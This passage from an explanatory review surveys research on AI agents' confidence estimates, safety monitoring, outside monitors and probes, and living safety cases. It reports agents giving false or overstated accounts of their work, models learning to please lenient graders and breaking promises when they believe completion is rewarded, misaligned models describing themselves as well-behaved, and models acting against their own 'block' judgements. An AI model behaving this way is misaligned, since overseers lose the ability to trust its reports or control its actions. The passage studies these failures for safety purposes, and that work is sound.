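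Training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, without making the agent worse at its tasks. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, which lowered its average confidence from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. But the estimates also became more informative. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

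The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game, TextWorld, it also got better at telling attempts apart, but only in the first few steps. An operator could use such estimates to decide which tasks to give to a person, but the estimates would be a weak basis for stopping an attempt halfway.

### Finishing the task and doing it safely

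All of these probabilities concern success at the task, whereas prediction confidence concerns safety. An agent could repair the booking website but leave patients' addresses open to the public, or it could give up on the repair without harming anyone. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) scores agents separately on how well they do a task and on whether their actions create risks, such as financial harm or loss of privacy.

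There is much less evidence about confidence in safety. The closest studies test whether an agent stops when it should, or whether it can describe its own harmfulness. They don't compare stated probabilities of harm with how often harm occurred.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask because of a small change, such as a contradictory instruction. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook might cancel before discovering that it couldn't make the new booking. A confidence estimate at the end of such a run could be accurate but come too late to help the passenger.

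An agent that recognises a danger in time may still fail to prevent it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models scenarios in which an action was possible but against the rules. In some cases, a model judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it when asked to choose what to do next. The researchers then altered the models' internal states. At the standard strength, changes that pushed the judgement towards "block" had at most 4% as much effect on the choice of action as changes aimed at the action itself. The shuttle's equivalent would be a working fog monitor with hardly any connection to the brakes.

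Models' general descriptions of themselves have matched their behaviour in some tests but not in others. Researchers can make a model broadly harmful by training it on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that harmful behaviour and self-assessed harmfulness rose and fell together across 15 models. But Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the match depended on the training examples. They trained six versions of one model and asked each whether it was more like a well-behaved AI system or a harmful one. Three versions nearly always chose the harmful description, which was accurate. The other three, trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, always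 chose the well-behaved description. Yet when given ten tries at each test question, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

A monitor that relied on this question would therefore pass three harmful models. Even an accurate answer describes the model in general, but the hospital needs to know whether the next command is safe.

Testing a stated probability of harm directly would take a lot of work. Computers can quickly produce the many thousands of runs needed to test a low probability, but somebody has to check each one for harms that nobody listed in advance.

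### When the agent writes the report

Checking what an agent did is easier than checking whether it was safe, because the agent's tools leave a record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the files the model had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the report either claimed a full review or didn't say that files had been skipped.

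The test was lenient, because it counted a file as opened if the agent read a single distinctive line. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

The same problem occurs in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted when challenged, 69% had overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database, but its repair discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. Smyth and colleagues report that developers have also disclosed cases in which their agents gave false accounts of their own actions.

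Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest stopping when an agent reports trouble and requiring evidence before accepting a report of success.

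An agent's silence about earlier problems is also weak evidence that there were none. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on records that already contained harmful actions. Many models avoided continuing these actions but rarely pointed them out. The best model pointed them out about 48% of the time, and most did so less than 10% of the time.

### Learning to please the grader

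Training can produce false reports even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an agent earns one point when a grader accepts its work, and the grader misses 70% of false claims of success. After a failed attempt, claiming success earns 0.7 points on average and admitting failure earns nothing, so training will favour the false claim.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, teaching some that the grader rewards finishing the task and others that it rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

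| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. It would have looked very honest if tested only under the conditions in the right-hand column. The experiment measured broken promises, not confidence estimates, and the versions were not finished products. But it gives good reason to doubt that a model's honest self-reports in a test will stay honest in operation if the model believes that different things are rewarded there.

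It also exposes a weakness in training agents to report calibrated confidence. Hathidara's method works because the game determines whether each attempt succeeded. For most office work, a person or another model has to judge success. If an agent succeeds half the time but a lenient grader passes 80% of its work, the same reward teaches it to report 0.8 on average. Its confidence would look well calibrated in any test that used the same grader. This problem is probably worse for safety, since a grader can easily overlook a file of addresses that the agent left open.

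### Estimates from outside the agent

A separate monitor doesn't receive the agent's rewards, and it can check the record of the agent's actions instead of relying on its report. Yang and colleagues built one that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the agent's earlier actions. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, without a checklist. The monitor checks whether a report is true, but not whether the work was safe.

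A second model used as a monitor may make the same errors as the first, so agreement between them can be misleading even when both are confident. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before the work began, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Asking them to look for bugs in finished solutions reduced agreement to 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

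Simpler monitors examine an agent's plan. *NEXUS* (2026) calculates a plan's risk score from nine features, including its length and whether it contains deletions or other irreversible steps. Correcting the scores against known outcomes cut their calibration error to less than a sixth of its original value. However, all 428 plans were synthetic, and the final test used only about 64 of them. A plan can also look harmless when the danger lies in something the agent hasn't yet discovered.

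Another option is to estimate success from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words throughout a run, as *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does. Training can change how well such signals predict success. Before Hathidara trained the small model, a measure of this kind predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. Afterwards, the stated confidence was better, and in an online shopping task the other measure did worse than chance.

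A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from a language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes while processing text. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) proposes a probe that averages the activations from the moments when an agent chose its actions and converts that average into a probability of success. Evidence from simpler tasks is mixed. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes recovered well-calibrated confidence on forecasting questions even though the model's stated probabilities were distorted. But in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe scored only 0.59 at recognising correct answers to multiple-choice questions, where 0.5 is chance. The model's calibrated confidence scored 0.62.

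Probes look more promising for safety in experiments by Chen and colleagues. When the models were choosing actions, probes could still detect whether an action broke the rules, with best scores of 0.76 to 0.88 on unfamiliar kinds of scenario. A program outside the model could use that signal to block an action the model would otherwise take. It would still have to handle false alarms, and the rules in these scenarios were much clearer than harm usually is.

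Any outside monitor must also be recalibrated when the agent changes, because its readings, like those of the driving predictors, depend on the failure rate in the calibration data. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines the problem of moving a predictor from one agent to another.

### Safety cases for models that keep changing

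A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight or give the agent a new tool, and either change may invalidate the tests in its safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a pattern for a "living safety case" that stays valid through such changes. The pattern includes a comparison of the new version with the old one, a way to reverse an update, and safety performance indicators linked to the safety case's claims. Each piece of evidence is dated and can be traced to the version that produced it.

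The outside world changes too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes the safety case as an ongoing process, partly because people find new ways to get past a model's safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise argues for managing risk throughout a system's life, as other safety-critical industries do.

Some useful indicators would be easy to measure. If a company audited 435 of its agent's reports each month and found false claims in 37%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The company would soon notice if an update raised the share to 50%, whereas a shuttle operator might wait years for comparable evidence about collisions. But a case for the agent's safety would still need separate evidence about harm, because an agent can report its actions accurately even when they are unsafe.

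It is unclear whether any developer keeps such a safety case up to date for a model in service. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* noted that the companies building the most advanced models had not yet published any safety cases. It proposed linking safety cases to the companies' safety policies, so that a change in either would prompt a review of the other.
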